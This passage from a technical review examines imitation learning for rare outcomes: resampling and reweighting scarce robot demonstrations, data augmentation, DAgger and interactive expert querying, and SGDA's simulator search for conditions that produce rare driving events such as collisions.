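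The table shows the shares the formula gives for these ten tasks, with the success rates Zhu and colleagues measured. The fourth column compares how often training draws a single wine-bottle demonstration with how often it draws a single bowl demonstration.

| $q$ | Share of draws, 46-demonstration task | Share of draws, 5-demonstration task | Draws per rare demonstration, relative to a common one | Average success |
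|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no resampling) | 29.9% | 3.2% | 1.0 | 26.5% |
| 0.75 | 23.9% | 4.5% | 1.7 | 25.1% |
| 0.5 | 18.4% | 6.1% | 3.0 | 25.1% |
| 0.25 | 13.8% | 7.9% | 5.3 | 27.1% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 9.2 | no result |

Resampling made no clear difference. Each success rate comes from about 900 attempts and has a standard error of more than one percentage point, so the four results are indistinguishable. They are also averages over all ten tasks, so losses on the common tasks could have offset gains on the rare ones. But any such gains were small compared with the benefit of more data. The same model trained on 38 to 47 demonstrations of every task succeeded in about 52 percent of attempts.

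To find out what goes wrong, Zhu and colleagues split each attempt into an approach, which ends when the gripper is close to the object, and the execution that follows. They compared the scarce and full datasets on the seven tasks that had 15 or fewer demonstrations in the scarce dataset. With scarce data, the risk of failing the approach was on average 4.0 times as high, and the risk of failing the execution after a successful approach was 1.6 times as high. They concluded that scarcity mainly damages the policy's spatial reasoning, meaning its ability to judge where the object is relative to the arm.

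Those ratios overstate the contrast because approaches rarely failed with full data, so the same increase in percentage points produces a larger ratio. The underlying counts show that both phases worsened by about 30 percentage points. Approach failures rose from 13 to 44 percent of attempts, and execution failures rose from 51 to 81 percent of the attempts that reached execution.

Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy, *approaching-phase augmentation*, that makes new examples from demonstrations of the common tasks. It extracts the approach phase, replaces the object with one from a rare task, re-renders the images and labels the result with an instruction such as "approach the wine bottle." It also rewords the original instructions so that they begin the same way. For a real robot, software detects the object in the camera image and paints the new one in its place.

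With six new examples per task, average success rose from 26.5 to 36.1 percent, and the common tasks improved too. Three examples per task gave 28.8 percent and nine gave 32.0 percent, possibly because too many approach-only examples distort the training mix. Neither part of the method worked alone. The new examples without the rewording gave 26.9 percent, and the rewording without the new examples gave 26.0 percent. On a real arm, success rose from 39.1 to 54.1 percent across six tasks with 4 to 20 demonstrations each.

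In simulation, the method recovered about 10 points of the 26-point gap between the scarce dataset and the full one. It couldn't be expected to close the whole gap, since it adds no new examples of execution.

### Why copies add weight but no variety

Five demonstrations show at most five starting positions, however often training repeats them. Suppose the wine bottle can stand in any of 20 equally likely places. Five independent demonstrations cover 4.5 of the places on average, and 46 cover 18.1. Drawing 46 times from the same five demonstrations still covers only 4.5 on average. Repetition doesn't reduce the missing mass either, because that depends on the number of independent recordings.

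Reweighting also makes training more sensitive to chance details of a few recordings. Statisticians measure this with the *effective sample size*, $(\sum_j w_j)^2/\sum_j w_j^2$, where $w_j$ is the weight on example $j$. Weighting the 154 demonstrations so that all ten LIBERO tasks count equally reduces the effective sample size to about 99.

With a large network, the weights may stop mattering. A policy that reproduces every recorded action exactly has zero loss under any set of weights, so the weights don't favor one such policy over another. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested weight ratios of up to 256 to 1 in image and text classifiers. The weights had a significant effect early in training, but after enough training the results for most ratios were indistinguishable from those without weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role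 of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed a theory of why this happens.

The effect of weighting can persist if training stops early, and *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that a different loss function restores it even in classifiers that fit all their training data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that weights still helped simpler models on imbalanced data. All four studies concern classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about robot policies. But they agree with the earlier gradient-descent example, in which a rare behavior was learned slowly because it made up a small share of the data. Extra weight speeds up that learning, but it can't add information that the recordings lack.

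### Cases where reweighting helped

Repeating the scarce demonstrations mostly worked in the tabletop experiments of Parekh and colleagues, who also tested methods that set the weights automatically. These methods solve

$$\min_\theta \max_\alpha \sum_i \alpha_i\big(L_i(\theta)-L_i^{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $L_i$ is the policy's loss on behavior $i$, $L_i^{\text{ref}}$ is a target for that loss, and the weights $\alpha_i$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. Training alternates between moving weight toward the behaviors that are furthest above their targets and improving the policy under the new weights.

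How well reweighting works depends on the choice of target. *Re-Mix* (2024) takes its target from a reference policy trained on the original data, and reports that its mixtures outperform naive ones by 38 percent and those chosen by human experts by 32 percent. Parekh and colleagues propose a *meta-gradient* method, which searches for the mixture that gives the lowest loss on each behavior and uses that loss as the target.

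| Method | Target loss | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | None | Assumes that all behaviors are equally hard and need equal precision |
| Zero target | Zero for every behavior | Favors the behavior with the highest loss, even if noise is the cause |
| Re-Mix | Loss of a reference policy | Can favor poor demonstrations |
| Meta-gradient | Lowest loss found for that behavior | Needs a separate search for each behavior, and imitation loss may not predict success |

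When Parekh and colleagues used 10 demonstrations of moving a slider and 20 of opening a drawer, Re-Mix raised success on the slider above the level reached with balanced data, but success on the drawer fell significantly. When a third of the demonstrations were poor, Re-Mix made the policy significantly worse on four of five behaviors.

The learned weights explain the problem. In a block-picking test with 60 good demonstrations and 30 poor ones, the good ones had 67 percent of the weight before reweighting. The zero target lowered their share to 50 percent and Re-Mix lowered it to 47 percent, while the meta-gradient method raised it to 94 percent. The meta-gradient policy succeeded significantly more often than the zero-target policy at all three block positions, and than the Re-Mix policy at two. In the drawer and slider test with poor demonstrations, the methods did not differ significantly.

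A model of the student driver would instead need to copy the poor demonstrations, because they show the student's mistakes. A method that cuts their weight from 33 to 6 percent could remove most of those mistakes from the model.

Reweighting has also worked on larger datasets. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) tested it on about 9,500 real robot episodes in seven groups, from 368 episodes of stacking cups to 4,786 of wiping tables. Average success was 64.1 percent when sampling followed group size, 68.4 percent with equal weights and 74.8 percent with Re-Mix. The ProMix method, a variant of Re-Mix that needs less compute because it learns the weights with a small model, reached 76.2 percent, which is not reliably different from Re-Mix. Success on the worst group rose from 47.2 percent with proportional sampling to 68.5 percent with ProMix. Without a reference model, the weights shifted toward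 noisy groups, and success on the worst group was 54.2 percent. Without a term that keeps the weights spread out, they collapsed onto one group, and success on the worst group was 48.7 percent.

*Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments at Waymo, a self-driving car company, with more than 5 million ten-second recordings. A separate model scored each recording by how likely a planner was to have a collision or near miss there in simulation. Three training schedules that favored high-scoring recordings used a tenth of the data and cut the collision rate from about 1.5 percent to between 1.17 and 1.25 percent. Training only on the hardest tenth made the policy no better, and sometimes worse, on easy recordings. The best overall results came from starting with an even mixture and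 gradually shifting toward difficult recordings.

The hardest tenth of Waymo's data contains about half a million distinct recordings, so the developers had plenty of variety to emphasize. Wang, Taş and colleagues (2025), in *FlowDrive*, describe a case with far less variety, where a million samples from a standard driving dataset might include 350,000 of a simple stationary scene and only one of a particular kind of lane change. At $q=0$, training would draw that one sample as often as all 350,000 stationary ones together. They instead group recordings by the shape of the car's path, so that a rare maneuver can share its extra weight with similar ones, and they found this effective.

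### Counterfactual training

A policy may also have useful examples of a rare task but ignore the parts of the image that distinguish it from a common one. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* with two tasks, moving the object to the left of a container and moving the one to its right. As the ratio of common to rare demonstrations rose from 1:1 to 20:1, the policy more often started toward the common task's object when instructed to move the other one. Hiding the relevant parts of the image strengthened this bias, and swapping which task was common reversed it.

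Their method hides the 10 percent of image patches that appear most relevant to both the instruction and the action. The network makes one prediction from the intact image, $z^+$, and another from the masked image, $z^-$. Training compares the expert's action with each prediction and also with $z^+-0.3z^-$, which encourages the network to use what the mask removed. The loss for an example of task $i$ is

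$$\mathcal L_i=\mathcal L_{\text{intact}}+\mu\,\mathcal L_{\text{masked}}+r_i\,\mathcal L_{\text{difference}},\qquad r_i=\frac{N_{\max}-N_i}{N_{\max}-N_{\min}}.$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of demonstrations of task $i$, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the masked term. On the LIBERO tasks, $r_i$ is 0 for the task with 46 demonstrations, 0.76 for the one with 15 and 1 for the one with 5. The method therefore gives rare tasks extra weight, but applies it to a new training signal rather than to more copies of the old one.

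Average success on the ten LIBERO tasks rose from 40.8 to 53.0 percent, compared with 44.8 percent for approaching-phase augmentation and 57.2 percent for the full dataset. The 40.8 percent baseline is far above the 26.5 percent that Zhu and colleagues measured with the same model and number of demonstrations, so only comparisons within each study are reliable.

Success rose by about 14 points on the three most common tasks and 11 points on the other seven, so the improvement was not concentrated on the rare tasks. The most common task gained almost 12 points even though its $r_i$ is zero, while the rarest went only from 0 to 2.4 percent. On two real robots, each with two policies, the method beat approaching-phase augmentation by 6 to 8 points, but there was no baseline that used neither. Each training step took about 1.07 seconds instead of 0.61, but the method adds no computation when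 the robot acts.

### When more weight is enough

The number of distinct rare examples explains much of the difference between these results, but the variety needed for each task also matters. Ten demonstrations were enough for a slider that never moves, but nine were too few for a block that a switch often obstructs. The LIBERO policy had to learn seven rare tasks from 5 to 15 demonstrations each, and repeating them helped little. The quality of the rare examples matters too, since automatic methods can treat noise as a behavior that needs more training.

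A developer can check which problem is present by comparing the policy's error on rare demonstrations used in training with its error on rare demonstrations held out from training. If the error is high on both, the rare examples may have too little influence, and giving them extra weight is worth trying. However, conflicting actions in the demonstrations can also cause high error on both, and extra weight does not resolve the conflict. If the error is low on the training examples but high on the held-out ones, the policy has memorized the training examples, and the developer needs more varied ones.

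No weighting scheme can help with an outcome that is absent from the data. An importance weight is a situation's probability in use divided by its probability in the training data, so it is undefined when the training probability is zero. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the example of a medical dataset that contains no women, which reweighting cannot make representative. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to cases outside the training data, but the extended method needs some examples of those cases.

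If the student driver's recordings contain no collisions, the weighted loss has no term for collisions, no matter what weights are used. A single recorded collision adds one, but it shows only one of the conditions under which the student crashes. Finding the others requires new recordings.

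## Why does collecting data along the learner's own path not reach rare outcomes?

DAgger, the best-known method for collecting new demonstrations, gathers them in the situations that the learner's own driving leads to. This fixes a serious weakness of behavior cloning, which has no examples of how to recover from the learner's mistakes. It helps much less with events that are rare on the road, such as another car suddenly cutting in, because the learner seldom encounters them as it drives.

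### How DAgger works

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the DAgger algorithm. Behavior cloning produces the first policy. In each later round, the current policy runs and the expert labels the states it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes. A new policy then trains on all the data so far. Finally, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

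The expert can also take control at random moments while the policy runs. This helps in early rounds, when a poor policy would otherwise fill the dataset with states that a better policy will never visit. The expert's share of control must shrink toward zero as the rounds continue.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a human steered a kart around a track floating in space. A policy trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger and about 1,000 new examples per round, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that jumped over obstacles from well back. The cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle, a position that appeared in none of the demonstrations. DAgger's early policies got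 stuck there too, but the expert supplied the right actions for those positions, and later policies learned to get free.

In both games, the missing situations were rare only because the expert avoided them. They became common as soon as the learner played.

### What a mistake costs

DAgger's guarantee depends on how costly a single mistake is. Let $\varepsilon_E$ be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits, and let $\varepsilon_L$ be the same probability averaged over the states the policy itself visits. If an episode has $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, the policy's expected loss of reward compared with the expert satisfies both

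$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le H^2\varepsilon_E \qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le \mu H\varepsilon_L .$$

Behavior cloning reduces $\varepsilon_E$, while DAgger reduces $\varepsilon_L$. With a suitable loss function, enough data per round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to $H$, at least one of DAgger's policies has an $\varepsilon_L$ close to the lowest average error any single policy could achieve on the states from all rounds.

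The *recoverability parameter* $\mu$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward:

$$\mu=\max_{s,a,t}\big[Q_t(s,\pi^*(s))-Q_t(s,a)\big].$$

Here $Q_t(s,a)$ is the expected reward from step $t$ onward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert makes every later decision. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) uses a closely related constant and describes it as the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake.

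The bound with $\mu$ comes from handing control to the learner one step at a time. Suppose the learner controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest. Giving the learner one more step changes the expected reward only if the two would act differently at that step, and the change is at most $\mu$. Adding this up over $H$ steps gives $\mu H\varepsilon_L$.

For an episode of 450 steps with one wrong action per 1,000, behavior cloning's bound on lost reward is $450^2\times 0.001$, or about 203 of a possible 450 units. If the expert can undo any mistake within five steps, so that $\mu=5$, DAgger's bound at the same error rate is 2.25 units. If one mistake can lose the whole episode's reward, $\mu$ is 450 and the two bounds are equal.

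Drifting toward the edge of a lane does little harm if a competent driver then takes the wheel. But if a car cuts in and the policy fails to brake, a moment later even a competent driver may be unable to prevent a crash. *Supplementary Material for Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning* (Prakash, Behl and colleagues) points out that close encounters with cars and pedestrians can make $\mu$ proportional to $H$ in dense city traffic. DAgger's guarantee then grows with $H^2$, as behavior cloning's does.

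A policy can have a small average loss and still fail completely on a rare event. If a car cuts in during one episode out of 500 and the policy loses all 450 units whenever this happens, its average loss is only 0.9 units, less than half the 2.25 units in the favorable example.

### The learner drives, but the world supplies the situations

In Shah and colleagues' notation, $d(\pi,e)$, $\pi$ is the policy and $e$ is the environment condition. DAgger replaces $\pi$ in every round but normally keeps drawing $e$ from the same distribution. If $e$ determines whether another car cuts in, changing the policy does not change how often cut-ins happen.

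Suppose a developer records 100 demonstrations and then runs five rounds of DAgger with 100 episodes each. If a car cuts in once in 500 episodes, the 600 episodes contain 1.2 cut-ins on average and have a 30 percent chance of containing none. The expert labels 225,000 moments from the learner's driving, but if a cut-in lasts ten moments, only about ten of those labels are for moments during a cut-in. Collecting 20 cut-ins this way would take 10,000 episodes on average. If the developer could choose conditions in which a car cuts in during half of the episodes, it would take about 40 episodes.

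The learner's behavior can change these frequencies somewhat. A policy that leaves a large gap ahead may lead more cars to cut in, and one that follows too closely will have more near misses. But even if the learner's driving doubled the rate of cut-ins, they would still occur only once in 250 episodes. The effect is large only when the learner causes the event, as when the kart fell off the track, and such events become rarer as the policy improves.

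Modeling the student driver raises a further problem, because the learner controls the car during DAgger's rollouts. Any crash therefore results from the learner's driving, not the student's. The student's labels record what the student would do at each moment, but the student has to drive the car to show whether they would have crashed under that condition.

The labels may also be unreliable. A student who picks an action while looking at a recorded scene may choose to brake, but in the car would have been looking the other way. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) mentions inconsistencies from labeling after the fact as a known problem, which methods can reduce by having the expert take control for part of an episode. If a model is meant to reproduce human errors, such inconsistencies could remove those errors from its training data.

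### Why asking the expert does not improve the worst case

Rajaraman and colleagues' worst-case limit holds even for learners that can query the expert. In their *active* setting, the learner chooses a policy for each of $N$ episodes, receives the expert's action in every state it visits, and can revise its policy after each episode.

The proof uses an environment that draws the first state from a fixed distribution. If the learner takes the expert's action, it earns one unit of reward and the environment draws the next state from the same distribution. Any other action leads to a dead end, where the learner earns no more reward and learns nothing useful about the expert. The most informative policy therefore follows the expert at every step, and its $N$ episodes contain the same information as $N$ ordinary demonstrations. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, because in this environment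 the learner can lose a whole episode's reward through a single mistake.

The proof assumes that the learner cannot choose its starting conditions. In this setting, the learner also cannot control later states, because every correct action leads to another state drawn at random. The learner can choose only its policy, and no policy makes a rare state more likely.

In the example, with 100 states, 50 steps, 10,000 episodes and many possible actions, even the best learner under this restriction loses about 4 of 50 units of reward on average. If the learner could instead keep the environment in a chosen state for a whole episode, one demonstration would show the expert's action in that state at every step. It could then cover every state except the dead end in 99 episodes, and the loss would be zero. Choosing only the first state would help much less, because the later states would still be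 random and the expert in this example can act differently at each step.

The comparison overstates the benefit of targeted collection because it assumes a complete list of states and full control over them. A developer who does not know which situations are missing has neither. However, the lower bound does not count against choosing conditions, because it applies only to learners that cannot choose them.

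### Where interaction does help

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need* narrows the theoretical case for DAgger further. Its guarantee for behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, described earlier, limits the expected loss of reward to the order of $R\log|\Pi|/N$, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. The corresponding bound for a version of DAgger is

$$\frac{\mu}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log|\Pi_h|,$$

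where $|\Pi_h|$ is the number of candidate rules for step $h$. If the policy has separate parameters for every step, the sum is about $\log|\Pi|$, and DAgger gains whenever $\mu$ is much smaller than $R$. Most neural policies share their parameters across steps. Each term can then be as large as $\log|\Pi|$, so the bound becomes $\mu H\log|\Pi|/N$, which is no better than behavior cloning's unless $\mu$ is well below 1. This is a real limit for methods in general. Even with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and $\mu=1$, no method that queries the expert can guarantee a loss below the order of $H/N$.

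Interaction can still help when the expert is hard to represent. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need* gives a two-step example in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, while the right second action is easy to learn. Behavior cloning has to learn the pattern, but DAgger can get the first action wrong, learn to correct it in the second step, and match the expert's reward after a few episodes.

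*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) develops this idea into a method that queries the expert along the learner's own path. The learner's model then has to be able to represent the expert's value function (the expected future reward), but not the expert's full policy. In experiments, this allowed learning with fewer parameters. The method suits a robot that only has to perform as well as the expert. But a model of the student driver also has to reproduce the complicated first step, so earning the same reward another way would defeat its purpose.

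A learner can also benefit from exploring. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need* gives another example, with two possible experts and one state that would immediately reveal which is the real one. The expert never visits that state, so demonstrations never show it, and DAgger never visits it either because it does not explore deliberately. DAgger's expected loss remains of order $H/N$, while a learner that heads for the revealing state needs only a few episodes, however long the task. The example is contrived, as the paper acknowledges, but it shows a real weakness of DAgger. The learner in this example can at least reach the informative state through its own actions, whereas a learner on the road cannot make another driver cut in on demand, however it steers.

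Li and Zhang make a stronger case for interaction by counting the cost of each labeled state rather than each episode. Earlier comparisons counted whole episodes, so 450 labels from one episode cost the same as one demonstration. Li and Zhang instead let a label from the interactive expert cost $C\ge 1$ times as much as a state in an ordinary demonstration. Their method, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the episode, asks for the expert's action and updates the policy immediately. After $n$ labels, its loss is of order $\mu H\log|\Pi|/n$. At the same total cost, behavior cloning has a guarantee of order $RH\log|\Pi|/(Cn)$, so STAGGER has the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/\mu$.

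If the total reward $R$ is at most 450 and one mistake loses at most $\mu=5$ of it, $R/\mu$ is 90, so an interactive label could cost many times as much as an ordinary one and still be worthwhile. If one mistake can lose all the reward, $R/\mu$ falls to 1 and the guaranteed advantage disappears. On several simulated walking and running tasks, STAGGER matched or beat behavior cloning with half as many labels.

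Li and Zhang also construct a task in which demonstrations and interaction work far better together than either does alone. An agent walks along a cliff edge, where any mistake is fatal, and occasionally moves to a safe slope, where a mistake leads to a rest area. The expert never enters the rest area, so a cloned policy that ends up there hasn't learned how to leave. A learner without demonstrations keeps falling off the cliff before it can explore anything else. With enough demonstrations to survive on the edge, the learner soon reaches the rest area and can ask the expert how to leave. As with Mario's obstacle, the learner reaches the rest area through its own mistakes.

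### Choosing when to ask

Li and Zhang assume that running the policy takes no resources, which is nearly true in a simulator. A developer could then run 10,000 episodes and ask the expert only about the 20 in which a car cut in. This saves the expert's time, but it requires a way to detect those 20 episodes. It also doesn't change the conditions under which the policy runs. Choosing when to ask the expert only selects among the situations that occur, and those depend on where the data is collected.

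The simplest way to choose when to collect a demonstration is to let a human watch the learner and take over. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes this approach, which the 2019 method HG-DAgger made popular. The learner proposes an action, the human decides whether to intervene, and the policy trains on the states and actions recorded while the human was in control. A human can recognize dangers that the policy misses, and the data records the human actually driving. The human has to watch continuously, though, and sees only one cut-in every 500 episodes.

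Other methods let the learner request help. Ensemble-DAgger trains several policies and asks the expert when their proposed actions differ by more than a fixed threshold. Such triggers work only if the policy is uncertain where it is about to fail. But Cai and colleagues show a simulated drive in which the uncertainty measure gave no warning when the car ahead suddenly turned right, and later triggered a request for help on a curve that the policy could already handle.

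Their alternative, AIM, learns the trigger from human interventions. It trains a score to be $-1$ for actions the human took and $+1$ for the policy's own actions in the same states, if those differ substantially from the human's. Training also spreads high scores back to earlier states, so that the learner can request help before the mistake happens. The score falls as the policy comes to agree with the human, so the learner makes fewer requests. Cai and colleagues report a 40 percent improvement in takeover cost and learning efficiency over Thrifty-DAgger, an earlier uncertainty-based method. But AIM's direct evidence of disagreement comes only from states in which the human has driven. If no car has ever cut in, the trigger has to generalize to that situation, just as the policy does.

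*ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) has the robot show its planned action when it asks for help. The teacher can approve the plan, correct it, or relabel it as a correct demonstration of a different task. For example, a plan to pick up the wrong block can serve as a demonstration for an instruction that names that block. The robot adjusts its threshold for asking to maintain a target the user chooses, such as a minimum success rate or a *sensitivity*, the share of failures it catches by asking. It also asks at random sometimes, which helps it estimate how well the threshold works. The method suits robots that choose among ready-made skills such as grasping, because a teacher could not review a new plan many times per second.

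A trigger can meet a target for overall sensitivity and still miss rare failures. If cut-ins cause fewer than 5 percent of a policy's failures, a trigger could catch 95 percent of all failures and miss every cut-in. False alarms are also a problem. If cut-ins occur in one of every 500 episodes, a trigger that catches them all but also fires in 5 percent of other episodes would produce about 25 false alarms for each cut-in. At that rate, even a perfect trigger would find only one cut-in per 500 episodes on average.

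Seeking out the most unfamiliar situations won't necessarily help. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) finds that uncertainty shows where a learned model of the environment is incomplete, but not which gaps matter for imitation. Its method, RECON, favors uncertain states from which it predicts that the policy can return to expert-like behavior, which steers exploration toward slightly unfamiliar states and away from remote ones. In tests, these predictions correlated strongly with the policy's actual ability to recover. This preference is sensible for a robot that should learn to recover, but it would be a poor one for a model of the student driver, because a crash is among the least recoverable states.

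### Choosing which moments to keep

*Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving* (Prakash, Behl and colleagues, 2020) tested DAgger in the CARLA simulator with dense traffic and many pedestrians. The first policy trained on ten hours of expert driving. In the training town and weather, plain DAgger completed 46 of 100 test episodes after the first round, 46 after the second and 36 after the third. In new weather, it completed 41, 39 and 38.

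Prakash and colleagues attribute the decline to the mix of data. Each round added mostly ordinary driving, such as following a lane, so the number of common examples grew faster than the variety of rare situations. The combined dataset ended up similar to the original expert data, at least in a version of DAgger that started from expert driving with added steering disturbances. Every added hour of lane-following reduces hard braking's share of the data, and therefore its share of the loss, as discussed earlier.

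The decline is less certain than the explanation for it. With 100 episodes per result, a drop of ten points is only about 1.4 standard errors. When Prakash and colleagues trained the version with steering disturbances from five random seeds and tested it in a new town with new weather, its average success improved little overall but did not decline, going from 14.6 percent at the start to 15.2, 13.2 and then 17.8 percent.

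To address this, they kept only *critical states* from the learner's driving. The expert labeled all of the roughly 15 hours of driving from each round, and a rule then selected the states that seemed most useful, about two hours' worth in the first round. These replaced randomly chosen expert data, so the dataset stayed at ten hours. After three rounds, the policy completed 58 of 100 episodes in the training conditions and 54 in new weather, compared with 36 and 38 for plain DAgger, and these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

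Prakash and colleagues also compared five selection rules, starting from a policy trained on expert data with steering disturbances. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Rule for selecting states | Training conditions | New weather | New town | New town and weather | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 36 | 40 | 18 | 24 | 29.5 |
| Largest braking errors | 50 | 57 | 33 | 26 | 41.5 |
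| Largest errors in all controls | 50 | 48 | 30 | 28 | 39.0 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 39 | 36 | 23 | 27 | 31.3 |
| Expert's own states with the highest loss | 51 | 54 | 23 | 26 | 38.5 |
| Intersections and turns | 55 | 51 | 33 | 23 | 40.5 |

Uncertainty was clearly the worst rule for choosing states. It found so many states in which the expert braked that the policy became overcautious and often ran out of time. The other four rules performed too similarly to rank. One of them used only states that the expert had visited, which makes it a form of reweighting, and it still gained nine points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from changing the mix of examples rather than from collecting data along the learner's own path.

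The 15 hours of dense traffic contained many close encounters for these rules to select. If the event had occurred only once in 500 episodes, there would have been almost nothing for the same rules to select. The rule for intersections and turns was based only on the car's location and not on the policy's errors, yet it did about as well as the best of the others. A simulator can be used to go further and start each episode at an intersection with another car about to cut in.

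## How can an algorithm choose environments that produce rare outcomes?

A developer who knows that cut-ins lead to the missing outcome can start every episode with a car about to cut in. Often, though, the developer can describe the outcome but not its causes. For example, the student driver might collide while braking hard only under certain combinations of the other car's route, speed and starting distance, and finding these at random would take many episodes. Shah and colleagues designed Specification-Guided Data Aggregation (SGDA), an algorithm that searches a simulator for such combinations and then has the expert drive under some of them.

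SGDA begins with ordinary demonstrations and a policy trained on them by any imitation method. Each round then has four steps:

1. Run the imitator under many environment conditions, searching for conditions that lead to each possible outcome.
2. Select conditions under which the expert and the imitator seem likely to reach different outcomes.
3. Record the expert driving under the selected conditions.
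4. Add the recordings to the dataset and retrain the policy.

In the experiment, SGDA started with 200 demonstrations. In each of two rounds, it ran the imitator under 200 conditions and recorded the expert under 100 of them.

### Searching for every outcome

The user first names $l$ yes-or-no properties in a formal logic that a program can check. These divide all episodes into $2^l$ outcomes, and SGDA tries to collect runs of every outcome in roughly equal numbers. Before each run it has to decide which outcome to look for. Let $n_j$ be the number of runs so far that ended in outcome $j$, and let $T_j$ be the number of times the search has aimed at it. The shortfall of outcome $j$ compared with the most common one is

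$$Q_j=\max_i n_i-n_j,$$

and the next target is the outcome with the highest value of

$$Q_j+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{T_j}},$$

where $t$ is the total number of attempts and $c$ is a constant. This is an *upper-confidence-bound* rule, a standard way to divide trials among options of uncertain value. The first term favors outcomes with few runs. The second shrinks with every attempt, so the search gradually gives up on outcomes that it has sought many times. Without the second term, the search could spend its whole budget on an outcome that no condition produces.

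The constant has to suit the scale of the shortfalls. Suppose two outcomes have shortfalls of 45 and 42 runs, and no condition can produce the first. If $c=\sqrt2$, the second term is too small to offset the three-run difference within 100 attempts, so nearly all the attempts go to the impossible outcome. A larger constant, or shortfalls expressed as fractions, would avoid this. Shah and colleagues leave the user to tune the balance between the two terms.

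Once SGDA has a target, *Bayesian optimization* proposes a condition that may produce it. This method suits problems where each trial takes a lot of time or computation. It fits a statistical model, here a Gaussian process, to the scores of all the conditions tried so far. The model predicts a score for every untried condition and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The method then chooses a condition whose predicted score is high, or uncertain enough that the true score might be high. The simulator runs the imitator under that condition, and the method updates the model with the result.

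The score has to measure how close a run came to the target, since a yes-or-no result would give the search no direction. Shah and colleagues score collisions by the smallest distance between the two cars during the episode, halting by the car's lowest speed, and abrupt braking by its highest braking value. A combination of properties usually gets the score of whichever property is furthest from holding, so the search has to improve that one first.

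In each round, the first 100 runs use random conditions to give the model data to learn from, and the other 100 are aimed at particular outcomes. SGDA records each run under the outcome it produced. If a run aimed at a collision ends in a hard stop, it counts as a hard stop.

Such a search might find one set of conditions that causes a collision and then propose slight variations on it. To encourage variety, Shah and colleagues add a bonus when a run reaches its target. The bonus is proportional to the distance between that run and the most similar earlier run with the same outcome, so a new kind of collision earns a larger bonus than a near-copy of an old one. The bonus doesn't guarantee any minimum amount of variety.

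### Selecting conditions for the expert

After the search, SGDA has a pool of 200 conditions and the imitator's outcome under each, but not the expert's. It uses the previous round, in which both drove under the same conditions, to estimate where they will differ. For each outcome, $N$ is the number of conditions in that round under which at least one of them reached it, and $M$ is the number under which both did. The outcome's selection weight is $1-M/N$, or 1 if neither reached it.

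Shah and colleagues illustrate this with two properties, avoiding collisions and staying within the speed limit, and 20 conditions from the previous round. In ten of them, the expert neither collided nor sped. The imitator did the same in eight of these but collided without speeding in the other two. In the remaining ten conditions, the expert both sped and collided. The imitator also did both in five of these and sped without colliding in the other five.

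| Outcome | Expert | Imitator | Either ($N$) | Both ($M$) | Weight | Normalized weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision, within limit | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 0.2 | 7.4% |
| Collision, within limit | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 37.0% |
| No collision, speeding | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 37.0% |
| Collision, speeding | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 18.5% |

Dividing each weight by their total, 2.7, gives the last column. SGDA uses these values as the probabilities of drawing from each group when it selects the next batch from the pool. Conditions are grouped by the outcome the *imitator* reached under them. A batch of 100 would contain about 7, 37, 37 and 19 conditions from the four groups, if the pool has enough of each. If the imitator sped without colliding under only 20 of the 200 conditions, the batch can't include 37 different ones from that group.

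The third row shows why the method can work even when the imitator fails to reproduce an outcome. The imitator never collided in those episodes, but the expert collided in all five. Giving "no collision, speeding" a high weight therefore means collecting expert demonstrations in conditions that are likely to produce real collisions.

In this example, SGDA gives a weight of 0.5 to the group in which the imitator both sped and collided, because the imitator missed half of the expert's episodes of this kind. The weights are therefore not quite predictions of disagreement. Expert and imitator agreed every time in this group, so a prediction of disagreement would give it a weight of zero. SGDA's weighting makes sense if more demonstrations under similar conditions would help the imitator recognize the episodes it misses.

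The weights are also imprecise because they come from so few episodes. The weight of 1 for collisions within the speed limit is based on only two episodes. In the first round, SGDA has no earlier comparison to use, so it selects conditions from the pool at random. The weights therefore influenced only the last 100 of the 400 demonstrations in each of Shah and colleagues' experiments.

### The cost of more properties

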